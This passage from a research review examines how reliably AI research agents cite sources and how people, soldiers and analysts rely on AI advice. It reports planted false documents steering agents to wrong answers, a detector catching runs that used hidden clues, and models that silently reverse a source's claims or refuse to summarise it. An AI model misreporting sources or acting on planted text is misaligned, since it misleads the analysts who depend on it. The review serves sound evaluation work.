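False alarms would be the problem in routine use. METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. If ten runs in every 1,000 used a hidden clue, it would catch about ten and wrongly flag about 38, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. The mathematics problems also made detection easier, because a correct answer without a proper derivation is suspicious, whereas readers may not expect a threat estimate to include a derivation.

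### Contrary evidence

A report can leave out contrary evidence because the software never opened it, or because the software read it and ignored it. *DRNoise* (2026) shows both happening. In one of its 100 tasks, the software must identify which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered three shipments on time. Certificates, delivery records and other documents together identify one company, although no single document names it as the answer. The researchers added one ordinary-looking trade article that named a different company.

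| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents tended to stop searching earlier when they had the false article, and some kept its answer even after retrieving records that disproved it. Instructing them to verify the answer helped only partly. A report based on the article could have perfect citation precision, because the article states what the report claims.

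In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in long reports. They wrote 5,933 credible-looking false documents, and the agents they tested, including Gemini Deep Research, sometimes adopted the false conclusions. Defences applied before and after the agents' research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A report can be one-sided even if no one has planted anything. On DeepTRACE's 168 debate questions, the research agents gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers. The test is lenient, since an answer passes if it includes a single sentence for the other side.

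The order of search results also affects which evidence agents read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave agents the same studies on 200 research questions, with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. They scored each study from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Changing the order moved the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24. A statistical correction based on the search log reduced the difference to 0.15.

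The correction requires a fixed list of the documents the agent could have read and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one. An agency searching its own archive could keep both. The standard version gives every document equal weight, so it would count the port worker's story three times. Xiao and colleagues allow for weights that treat copies as one source, but someone has to identify the copies first.

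### Intelligence reports, and what the benchmarks miss

There appears to be no public test of citation precision or recall on intelligence reports, and the nearest work concerns cyber threats. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, ran three models on 350 threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident, which is a different problem from citing badly. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) instructed models including GPT-5 to base every field of their output on supplied evidence and to ask for more when that evidence was insufficient. Analysts would want the same rule, but including it in a prompt doesn't show how often a model follows it.

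It is hard to say how scores on public documents would carry over to classified ones. Outside researchers can't run these tests on classified reports, and an intelligence service that runs them will probably keep the results secret. The scores might improve in one respect, though this is a guess. Khan and Bhuyan's models misplaced far fewer citations on web pages than on Wikipedia questions, possibly because they had already learned much of Wikipedia. A model can't have memorised a classified report it has never seen, so it might post-rationalise less.

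Software that handles deceptive sources must report a lie accurately without treating it as true. DRNoise tests the second requirement, but it always leaves two sets of true records for the agent to find, and an intelligence service may have none. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate reporting with 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models treat as true. All 22 model versions tested summarised the conflicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 points when asked directly for a summary. On safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the source's claim without warning in 46.9% of cases. An analyst who asked for a summary of hostile propaganda could therefore receive a corrected version and never learn what the propaganda claimed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused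 to summarise such documents, which an analyst would at least notice.

Evidence in intelligence work also tends to arrive in fragments. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% correctly when given only the relevant files. When they had to search the whole folder, their scores fell to 68% to 81% overall, and 38% to 71% on questions that needed five linked look-ups. An audit showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how it graded answers, so small differences between models mean little. The financial questions all had known answers in the folder, whereas an intelligence analyst may be missing a document that connects the rest.

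None of these tests checks whether agreeing sources are independent. DeepTRACE comes closest with "source necessity", the share of a report's listed sources needed to cover its supported statements. In the four-sentence port draft, Report A alone covers both supported sentences, so the score is one in three. The low score might make an analyst ask whether Reports B and C add anything. But the score would be the same if those reports came from two more witnesses, in which case they would be the best reason to believe Report A.

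## Experiments with members of the public

Accurate citations are useful only if they help people judge assessments better. To test whether they do, researchers give people advice from a system that is sometimes wrong, vary what appears on the screen, and compare their decisions. Most participants so far have been members of the public paid a few dollars to answer everyday questions.

### Measuring reliance

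Suppose a system makes 100 assessments and gets 80 right. Two groups of people accept or reject each one without knowing which are wrong. Rejecting a wrong assessment counts as a correct judgment.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right assessments accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Right assessments rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong assessments accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong assessments rejected | 14 | 0 |
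| Correct judgments | 78 | 78 |

Group 1 accepted 80% of the right assessments and only 30% of the wrong ones, so it could tell good advice from bad. Group 2 accepted nearly everything and did well only because the system is usually right. Neither group beat the system, which scores 80 on its own.

The difference between the groups would show if the system got worse. If an update left only 50 of its 100 assessments right, and both groups kept accepting right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, Group 1 would make 75 correct judgments and Group 2 about 49.

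Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured more than overall accuracy or agreement. Accuracy was still the most common measure, but it can't distinguish these two groups. Agreement, the share of advice that people accept, can (70% against 98%), but higher agreement isn't necessarily better. Stated trust is a weaker guide than either, partly because people may trust a system whose output matches their opinions.

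The counts in the table don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because an analyst who already thought an attack on the port was likely could accept the 75% estimate without relying on it. About 20 of the 22 experiments therefore asked people for an answer both before and after the advice.

In the three experiments below that measured reliance, participants gave their answer only once, after seeing the advice. When an answer matched the advice, the researchers couldn't tell whether the participant had relied on it or would have given the same answer anyway. The experiments can still measure the effect of a display, because the researchers assigned displays at random and coincidental matches should be about equally common under each one.

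### Sources against explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and never learned which answers were right.

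| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column combines the other two, given that Theta was right half the time. Explanations made people more willing to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002).

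The researchers chose unusually deceptive questions, which most people in a pilot had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Participants followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when sources were on the screen, and even then they followed most of the wrong ones.

The better display depends partly on how often the system is right. If a system were right 80% of the time and people followed it at the rates in the table, they would be correct 65% of the time with sources alone, 66% with explanations alone and 69% with both. Explanations help at this level of accuracy because they lead people to follow the system more often, and the system is usually right. A service that cared most about catching wrong assessments would still do best with sources alone. People shown only sources rejected 32% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with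 23% when they also saw an explanation.

Participants followed a smaller share of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). In one contradictory explanation, Theta's output put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The result comes from only three questions, and the contradictions arose by chance, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. If the effect is real, making explanations consistent without correcting the answers would remove a useful warning.

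### Why they pull in different directions

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Results from the Theta experiment fit this account. When Theta answered correctly without sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one. Participants also rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

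People may not check sources even when checking is easy. Kim and colleagues found that participants opened a source for only 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source still usually gave its wrong answer. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't opened one. Part of this 13-point gap may be because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

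Sources can also increase trust among people who never read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

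Participants checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had them. In this experiment, checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

The two studies are compatible, because Ding and colleagues measured trust and didn't record whether anyone acted on a wrong answer. Citations may reassure people who never open them while helping those who do to notice mistakes, so the overall effect depends on how many people open them and what they find. Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but many of the research agents tested in 2025 cited passages that didn't support their claims. Such citations could reassure readers without helping anyone notice a mistake.

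Misleading explanations can be just as reassuring. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in an AI system's answers to 40 questions, of which it got 30 wrong and defended them with misleading explanations. Participants also gave the main reason for each rating:

| Main reason for the rating | Trust in right answers (1–7) | Trust in wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
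| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People named the explanation as their main reason about 65% of the time, and those ratings showed no reliable difference between right and wrong answers. People probably named their own knowledge when they had some, so the second row may mostly describe people who already knew the answer, and it doesn't establish that people should rely on what they know. Every answer came with an explanation, so we can't tell from the study how much trust the explanations added. The results do suggest that people who don't know a subject can't tell from a misleading explanation that an answer is wrong.

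### Evidence on the same screen

People read far more of the evidence when it was easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. The screen showed the verdict, a certainty score and two short documents that opened on the same page. The researchers randomly gave each person an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or no explanation. For each claim, people could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

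In this setting, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened no documents. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the AI's verdict in 41.1%. They accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The gap between these two rates is much wider than in any row of the Theta table.

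| Explanation shown | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The standard measure of effect size here is *partial eta squared*, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. It was 0.50 for whether the verdict was right, a very large effect, and 0.21 for whether the system's certainty was high or low. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to how often people accepted verdicts.

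A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), reprints this experiment with the same 208 people, so it doesn't count as a second result. The thesis adds a separate test of overreliance, which also showed no reliable difference between the groups (p = 0.307).

The experiment can't show whether the documents led to people's good judgment, because everyone had access to them. The task also made caution easy. Participants could choose "Do more research" with no downside and without having to say that the AI was wrong, whereas people using Theta had to pick an answer.

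Some of the mistakes were also easy to catch. The system accepted the claim that *all* tea bags contain harmful microplastics, although one of its two documents contained the words "not all tea bags". No report in the port case contains a sentence that contradicts the estimate so directly.

The explanations seem to have replaced some reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Reading less didn't measurably increase their mistakes, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and people could compare the two. With about 70 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small increase.

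In the pilot, several participants read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. An analyst with two short documents might not need an automated verdict either, but intelligence services have far more documents.

The researchers also hid who had written the documents, and participants complained about it. Some instead judged reliability by the format or the presence of statistics. Source descriptors would give an analyst a better basis for that judgment. Without them, a fabricator who included a few precise figures might seem more credible than an honest source who didn't.

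### Whether distrust causes checking

In the fact-checking experiment, people who reported using the evidence more tended to trust the system less. The correlation was −0.29, so trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in reported evidence use. Ding and colleagues similarly found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked.

Distrust of a system may make people check it, or checking it may make them distrust it because they find mistakes. Something else could also cause both, such as a careful temperament or, in the citation study, caring about the question.

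The timing of the measurements doesn't show whether reading the evidence lowered people's trust or distrust led them to read it. Warren and colleagues asked about trust at the end, after each participant had seen four wrong verdicts, and the people who read the evidence had the best chance of noticing them. In the citation study, people could look at a link before they rated the answer, and many of the links were random. Participants' comments support both explanations. One wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another found the AI less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

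A service might tell analysts that its software is unreliable, hoping that they will open more sources. But if distrust and checking are correlated because checking reveals mistakes, the warning might only make analysts reject good advice more often, without making them check more. To find out, researchers could randomly warn half of a group and count how many documents each half opens. They could also make half of another group read the evidence and then compare how much the two halves trust the software.

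### Showing the parts behind the advice

The experiment closest to the port case is about used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. A language model had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, explanations, or both.

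The combined verdict was right 75% of the time by design. These are the results per 100 decisions:

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 50.8 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With explanations | 53.9 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

The fullest display led to about five more correct decisions per 100 than the plainest one. People accepted more advice of every kind, which improved their scores because the advice was usually right, but they didn't get better at spotting errors. A participant who accepted everything would have scored 75, better than any of the four groups. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, similarly, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

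Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The net gain of about two correct decisions per 100 was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by about the same amount without measurably reducing rejection of wrong advice. Their gain of about three correct decisions per 100 was statistically significant.

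Showing people separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications did harm when the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, people accepted right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing this changed almost nothing.

The researchers had chosen the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the verdict more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. The mistake is understandable, because agreement between two assessments is usually some evidence that they are right. These two, however, came from the same model and could share its errors. An analyst who sees three matching reports about the port on a screen could make the same mistake.

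The finding about agreement rests on only eight listings where the parts agreed and the advice was wrong. Participants' lack of response to disagreement was reasonable, because disagreement didn't predict errors in this experiment. People might learn to use disagreement in a system where it predicted errors, especially if they found out afterwards which verdicts had been wrong.

### What carries over to trained analysts

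An intelligence service can use the same measures of reliance if somebody knows which assessments were right. Experimenters know the right answers, but a service often doesn't, and whether the port is attacked won't show whether 75% was a justified estimate. A service could instead test analysts on invented cases like the port one, whose designer knows where every report came from. It could then count how many analysts accept the 75% estimate with and without the reports on the screen.

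The percentages probably don't carry over to analysts. They depend on how often the system errs, how plausible its errors are and what people lose by rejecting its answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople and seven simulated the AI system. The participants judging Theta's answers and the car prices received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra by checking. An analyst whose name is on the report has more reason to check, although one with 50 drafts to approve in a morning might behave much like these participants.

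Expertise could help analysts reject wrong advice, but perhaps less than intelligence services hope. In the car experiment, participants who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice more often. An analyst may know the armed group and the port as well as those participants knew cars, but can't know whether an attack is coming the way a driver can know what a car is worth. Experiments with soldiers and intelligence staff are a better guide to what training adds.

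The effect of convenience seems the most likely to apply to analysts too, because it depends more on effort than on knowledge. People usually opened documents that were on the same page and mostly ignored links, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Putting the cited passage next to the claim takes little work and is unlikely to do harm, so an intelligence service could reasonably do it before anyone tests it on analysts.

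Sources are less certain to help in intelligence work. In the Theta experiment, opening a source helped because it usually contained the correct answer. Intelligence sources may lie, and several may repeat one person's story. None of these experiments asked people to work out whether documents that agreed had a common origin.

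## Experiments with soldiers and intelligence staff

Soldiers and intelligence analysts have training that the volunteers in most reliance experiments lack, and their mistakes can kill people. Only a few researchers have tested how they handle AI advice. In the largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian trainee officers through a shooting simulation for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The work closest to intelligence analysis is *The Devil You Don’t Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US intelligence agencies' university.

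| Study | Participants | Task | What they saw | Known right answers? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | A recommendation from an AI system or human analysts, sometimes with more detail | None reported | Fewer approvals for AI, but more detail reduced the gap |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Identify aircraft | A picture, then advice and a line about how well tested the adviser was | Yes | Cadets adopted wrong AI advice less often than the public did |
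| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Video, with or without AI-style labels | Yes, under the rules of engagement | Labels made no measurable difference |
| Hood | Nonexperts and experienced professionals | Vehicle-counting and text tasks | Simulated advice, with more or less detail about the model | Yes | Professionals were more accurate with more detail, or with a choice of detail |

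### Advice from a person or a machine

The West Point study is a useful baseline because the cadets saw no evidence behind the advice they received. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

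Cadets changed their answers after 14% of the advice they received, compared with 23% for a group of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from machines (6.5%) as on advice from people (6.1%), and the difference was not significant. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was "extensively tested" (8.5%) as when it was still in testing (4.6%). The percentages for each type of advice don't average to 14%, apparently because they are shares of all tasks.

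The study disclosed nothing about the adviser except the line about testing, and cadets clearly noticed it. This did not help them, because the advice was wrong equally often under either description. A real test record should be a better guide if the tests resemble the case being assessed. The recall figure for System H's duplicate search would help an analyst working on the port, unlike a bare statement that the system had "undergone extensive testing".

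For pictures clear enough that a careful viewer could check the AI's advice, a statistical model estimated the chance of adopting wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but accept that they haven't proved it.

Other differences between the groups could explain the result. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used chatbots. The model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, none of which predicted who would follow wrong advice. So if West Point's training did protect the cadets, it probably wasn't simply by teaching them facts about AI.

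Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and conclude that unjustified distrust is far more common than unjustified acceptance. The 44.4% is probably much too high. The researchers describe looking only at advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their total of 516 trials is too large for that. It is close to the number of easier pictures that came with any AI advice at all, since each cadet saw five such pictures and AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions:

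236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If cadets were right as often as in practice, this would account for about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but counting agreement as rejection looks like a bigger problem. The study provides decent evidence about overreliance but very little about underreliance.

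The Israeli participants, who worked with a replica of a real AI targeting system, were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Neither that essay nor the paper's abstract gives percentages, so the size of the preference is unclear.

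The difference in stakes could explain why cadets showed no such preference. Misidentifying an aircraft in a quiz has no imagined victims, whereas approving a strike on an occupied building does. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that is consistent with this explanation. Soldiers trusted crewed aircraft over drones when troops on the ground were under fire, although drone operators disputed this. The explanation is only a plausible guess, because the American and Israeli experiments also differed in the task and in participants' nationality and experience.

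### What "no automation bias" means

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine. The researchers looked for this bias because many legal scholars assume that officers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends without scrutiny. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a description of the project, the three researchers had asked whether decision-makers would defer more to AI or to human analysts, and the study found that they deferred more to human analysts.

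The study compares human and machine advisers, so it doesn't show whether people accept too many of the machine's mistakes. If officers approved 80% of the unjustified strikes proposed by human analysts and 65% of those proposed by a machine, they would be averse to the machine by the study's measure but would still approve most of its bad recommendations. The comparison also wouldn't show whether their distrust made them reject justified strikes.

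Participants in an experiment don't have a queue of targets waiting and may be more careful because researchers are watching, which may explain why the result seems at odds with press reports of very rapid approvals in Gaza. Officers can also distrust a system and still approve many of its recommendations. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Fifty a day is about 18,000 a year, so officers who rejected half of them would still approve some 90 times as many targets as the human process could supply. An officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, including any time spent on the evidence.

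### Whether more approvals meant better judgment

In the same study, more detailed information made participants less averse to the AI system. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice. Shereshevsky goes further, reporting that the extra detail eliminated the gap between the AI and human conditions.

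The best public evidence of what participants saw is a reader's comment under *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract. According to the reader, the second experiment showed strike scenarios "with three points of source data" and the first did not. A blog comment is weak evidence, and this one doesn't identify the three items. They could have been an intercepted call, a location record and an informant's report, or three facts from a single file. If they resembled Reports A, B and C, the display could have made a strike look well corroborated when the evidence for it came from one witness. In the used-car experiment, people accepted more wrong advice when they could see that two assessments agreed.

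If the comment is right, the comparison also has a problem, because the extra detail would separate two experiments rather than two randomly chosen groups within one. The participants might then have differed in other ways, or events between the two dates might have changed how they felt about AI or about strikes. If detail did close the gap, it may have done so by making people approve more of the machine's strikes, fewer of the human analysts' strikes, or both.

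Even if the detail did raise approvals of the machine's strikes, that could have been an improvement or the opposite. Take 100 invented strike proposals, of which 60 are justified and 40 aren't:

| Display | Justified strikes approved (of 60) | Unjustified strikes approved (of 40) | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little detail | 42 | 12 | 54 | 70 |
| More detail, better judgment | 54 | 12 | 66 | 82 |
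| More detail, worse judgment | 42 | 24 | 66 | 58 |

Aversion falls by the same amount in the last two rows. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need scenarios with right answers, but the published accounts report approvals but not accuracy. It is hard to define a right answer for a strike because reasonable officers can disagree about how much civilian harm a target justifies. Researchers could still settle part of the question in advance, for example by writing some scenarios in which the building is plainly the wrong one.

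The abstract doesn't define "more thoughtful", which might mean that people took longer, weighed more factors or felt surer of their decisions. None of these would guarantee a better decision. According to the reader's comment, people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If so, approvals partly reflected how participants felt about the enemy. Showing the source data might do little to change that, and a vengeful officer might even read the data as further reason to strike.

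This study is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation, and fair evidence that detail can make them more willing to accept one. An intelligence service would have to test separately whether detail prevents wrongful strikes.

### When people can see for themselves

The Australian simulation did have right answers, because the researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the trainee's orders and the laws of war. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In one series, a person came out of a cabin and approached a colleague while holding a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a person walked past holding a gun or a phone. Trainees could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively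 identified hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those produced by object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others, so the researchers could test for both benefits and harm. After accounting for other differences between clips, they found no statistically significant differences in results among correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels.

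Correct labels didn't measurably reduce mistakes in the clearer footage of the cabin series, even though participants made many. Dobos and colleagues don't report simple success rates, but one can calculate them from their statistical estimates, assuming a standard logistic model. In that footage, participants would have decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. In the other series, participants were right about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly have helped.

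With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. On the same assumption, the average success rate in the clearer cabin clips was about 70%, and the estimates are imprecise enough that correct labels might have raised it to 78%, a difference that would matter a great deal to the person holding the camera.

Participants may have ignored the labels because the team had warned them that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to rely on what they see rather than on an unfamiliar technology, even when they think it is probably accurate. Participants may also have been too busy watching for a gun to pay attention to the labels.

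In this experiment, unlike the others, the source evidence was always on the screen, because the label was the system's interpretation of the video being shown. People still made many mistakes, at least in the cabin clips. Seeing the video may have kept wrong labels from causing more mistakes, but it is equally plausible that nobody was reading the labels.

An analyst checking software that has marked a missile launcher in a photograph is in much the same position as the gunner, but has more time. The port case is different because the analyst can't see the two men and has only other people's accounts of them. People who rely on their own eyes when they can might rely more on the software when they have only such accounts, so the Australian result is probably a poor guide to how analysts would treat System H's 75%.

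### Detail about the model

Hood, of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, ran two pairs of experiments during a research fellowship in 2020–21, before ChatGPT existed. Participants did vehicle-counting and text tasks with simulated advice instead of a working AI system, so that Hood could control the advice's content and appearance.

One pair compared people who considered themselves experts on the task with people who didn't. The self-described nonexperts accepted significantly more of the system's recommendations when the format kept changing than when it stayed the same. Their questionnaire answers suggest they did this deliberately. People may rely on a system's conclusion when its display is unfamiliar because they would have to understand the display before they could question the conclusion. Hood recommends standard interfaces. These would be difficult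 to achieve for a service whose image detector, target recommender and drafting tool come from three suppliers. The recommendation would also be a reason not to redesign the analysts' screen with every update.

The other pair concerned how much the system explained about its recommendations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they received more explanation. They also reported relying more on the AI's advice, but their decisions showed that they hadn't.

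Accuracy can rise in this way even if people accept the same amount of advice. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An analyst with a plain display accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With a fuller display, the same analyst accepts 66 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The analyst accepts 70 answers both times, but correct judgments, which include rejections of wrong answers, rise from 70 to 82. This would be the ideal result of an explanation, and Hood's findings can be read this way. They could also mean that the fuller display made people work harder on the task itself without paying more attention to the advice.

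What professionals reported did not match what they did, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. The experiment Brookings published found that US troops' willingness to work with AI depends on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This finding is useful for designing a system soldiers will agree to use, but it doesn't show how often they will follow the system's mistakes. Hood's participants could not have accurately reported this about themselves either.

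Hood then let professionals choose how much explanation they received. They became more accurate whichever level they chose, and disliked the system less. Since even those who chose little detail improved, the content of the explanation can't be the only reason. Hood also found that people engaged more with the task when they could customise the display, so having a choice may have helped mainly by keeping their attention.

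These findings are not evidence that seeing sources helps, because the "high explainability" display showed statistics about the model rather than the material behind a recommendation. In the port case, the equivalent would be showing an analyst the recall of the duplicate search but not Reports A, B and C. The figure might make the analyst cautious about every assessment from System H, including the sound ones. Still, offering a choice of detail takes little effort, and a service could do it for source passages as easily as for statistics. The log would then have to record which level each analyst had chosen, so that a reviewer would know what had been on the screen.

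### Testing analysts on shared sources

Participants in these four studies never had to decide whether several documents came from one person, which is the judgment that went wrong at the port. Testing it properly requires two versions of the same case. In the first, all three reports come from one worker. In the second, three witnesses saw the two men separately, but their reports look just as similar. The 75% estimate is wrong in the first version and right in the second.

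Researchers could give each version to analysts with and without a display of the reports' histories. A good display would lower acceptance of the 75% estimate when the reports came from one worker and not change it when they came from three witnesses. If acceptance fell in both versions, the display would only have made analysts more suspicious, and a service that adopted it would miss some real attacks.

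The sample needed is large for a secret organisation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 analysts in each of the four groups, or 372 in all, if each judged a single case. They would need fewer if each analyst judged several cases, but the cases would have to differ enough that analysts didn't learn from the first one to look for a shared source.

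## Interviews, observation and reports from working systems

Experiments show how people handle a few prepared cases, but not how they work when the cases are real, the files are long and a superior is waiting. To learn that, researchers have to observe or interview analysts, and reporters have to rely on what officers are willing to tell them.

### Crime analysts and a ranked list

The closest observation comes from police work. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use software that looks for sexual offences by the same unknown offender. The national database holds about 37,000 cases. An analyst starts with one offence, and the software ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. Coloured cells beside each probability show how much each of five features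 contributed to it: similar behaviour, distance, time between the offences, time of day, and the difference in the victims' ages.

The analysts could also open a *behavioural matrix*, a table of the recorded behaviours that two offences share. It doesn't use the model's predictions, and analysts already made such tables by hand.

Each analyst worked through two or three real series that they didn't know. The 16 sessions usually lasted 75 to 120 minutes. The screen showed the 20 highest-ranked offences. At least one of these was truly linked to the first, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew that. An eye-tracker recorded where the analysts looked, and the software logged each time they opened the matrix.

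The analysts looked most at the case reference numbers, which they needed to find the cases in their other databases, so they seem to have used the list mainly to decide which files to read. They looked next most at the columns for distance and similar behaviour. Towards the bottom of the list they stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at those two columns, so they could still have noticed a nearby offence that the model had ranked low.

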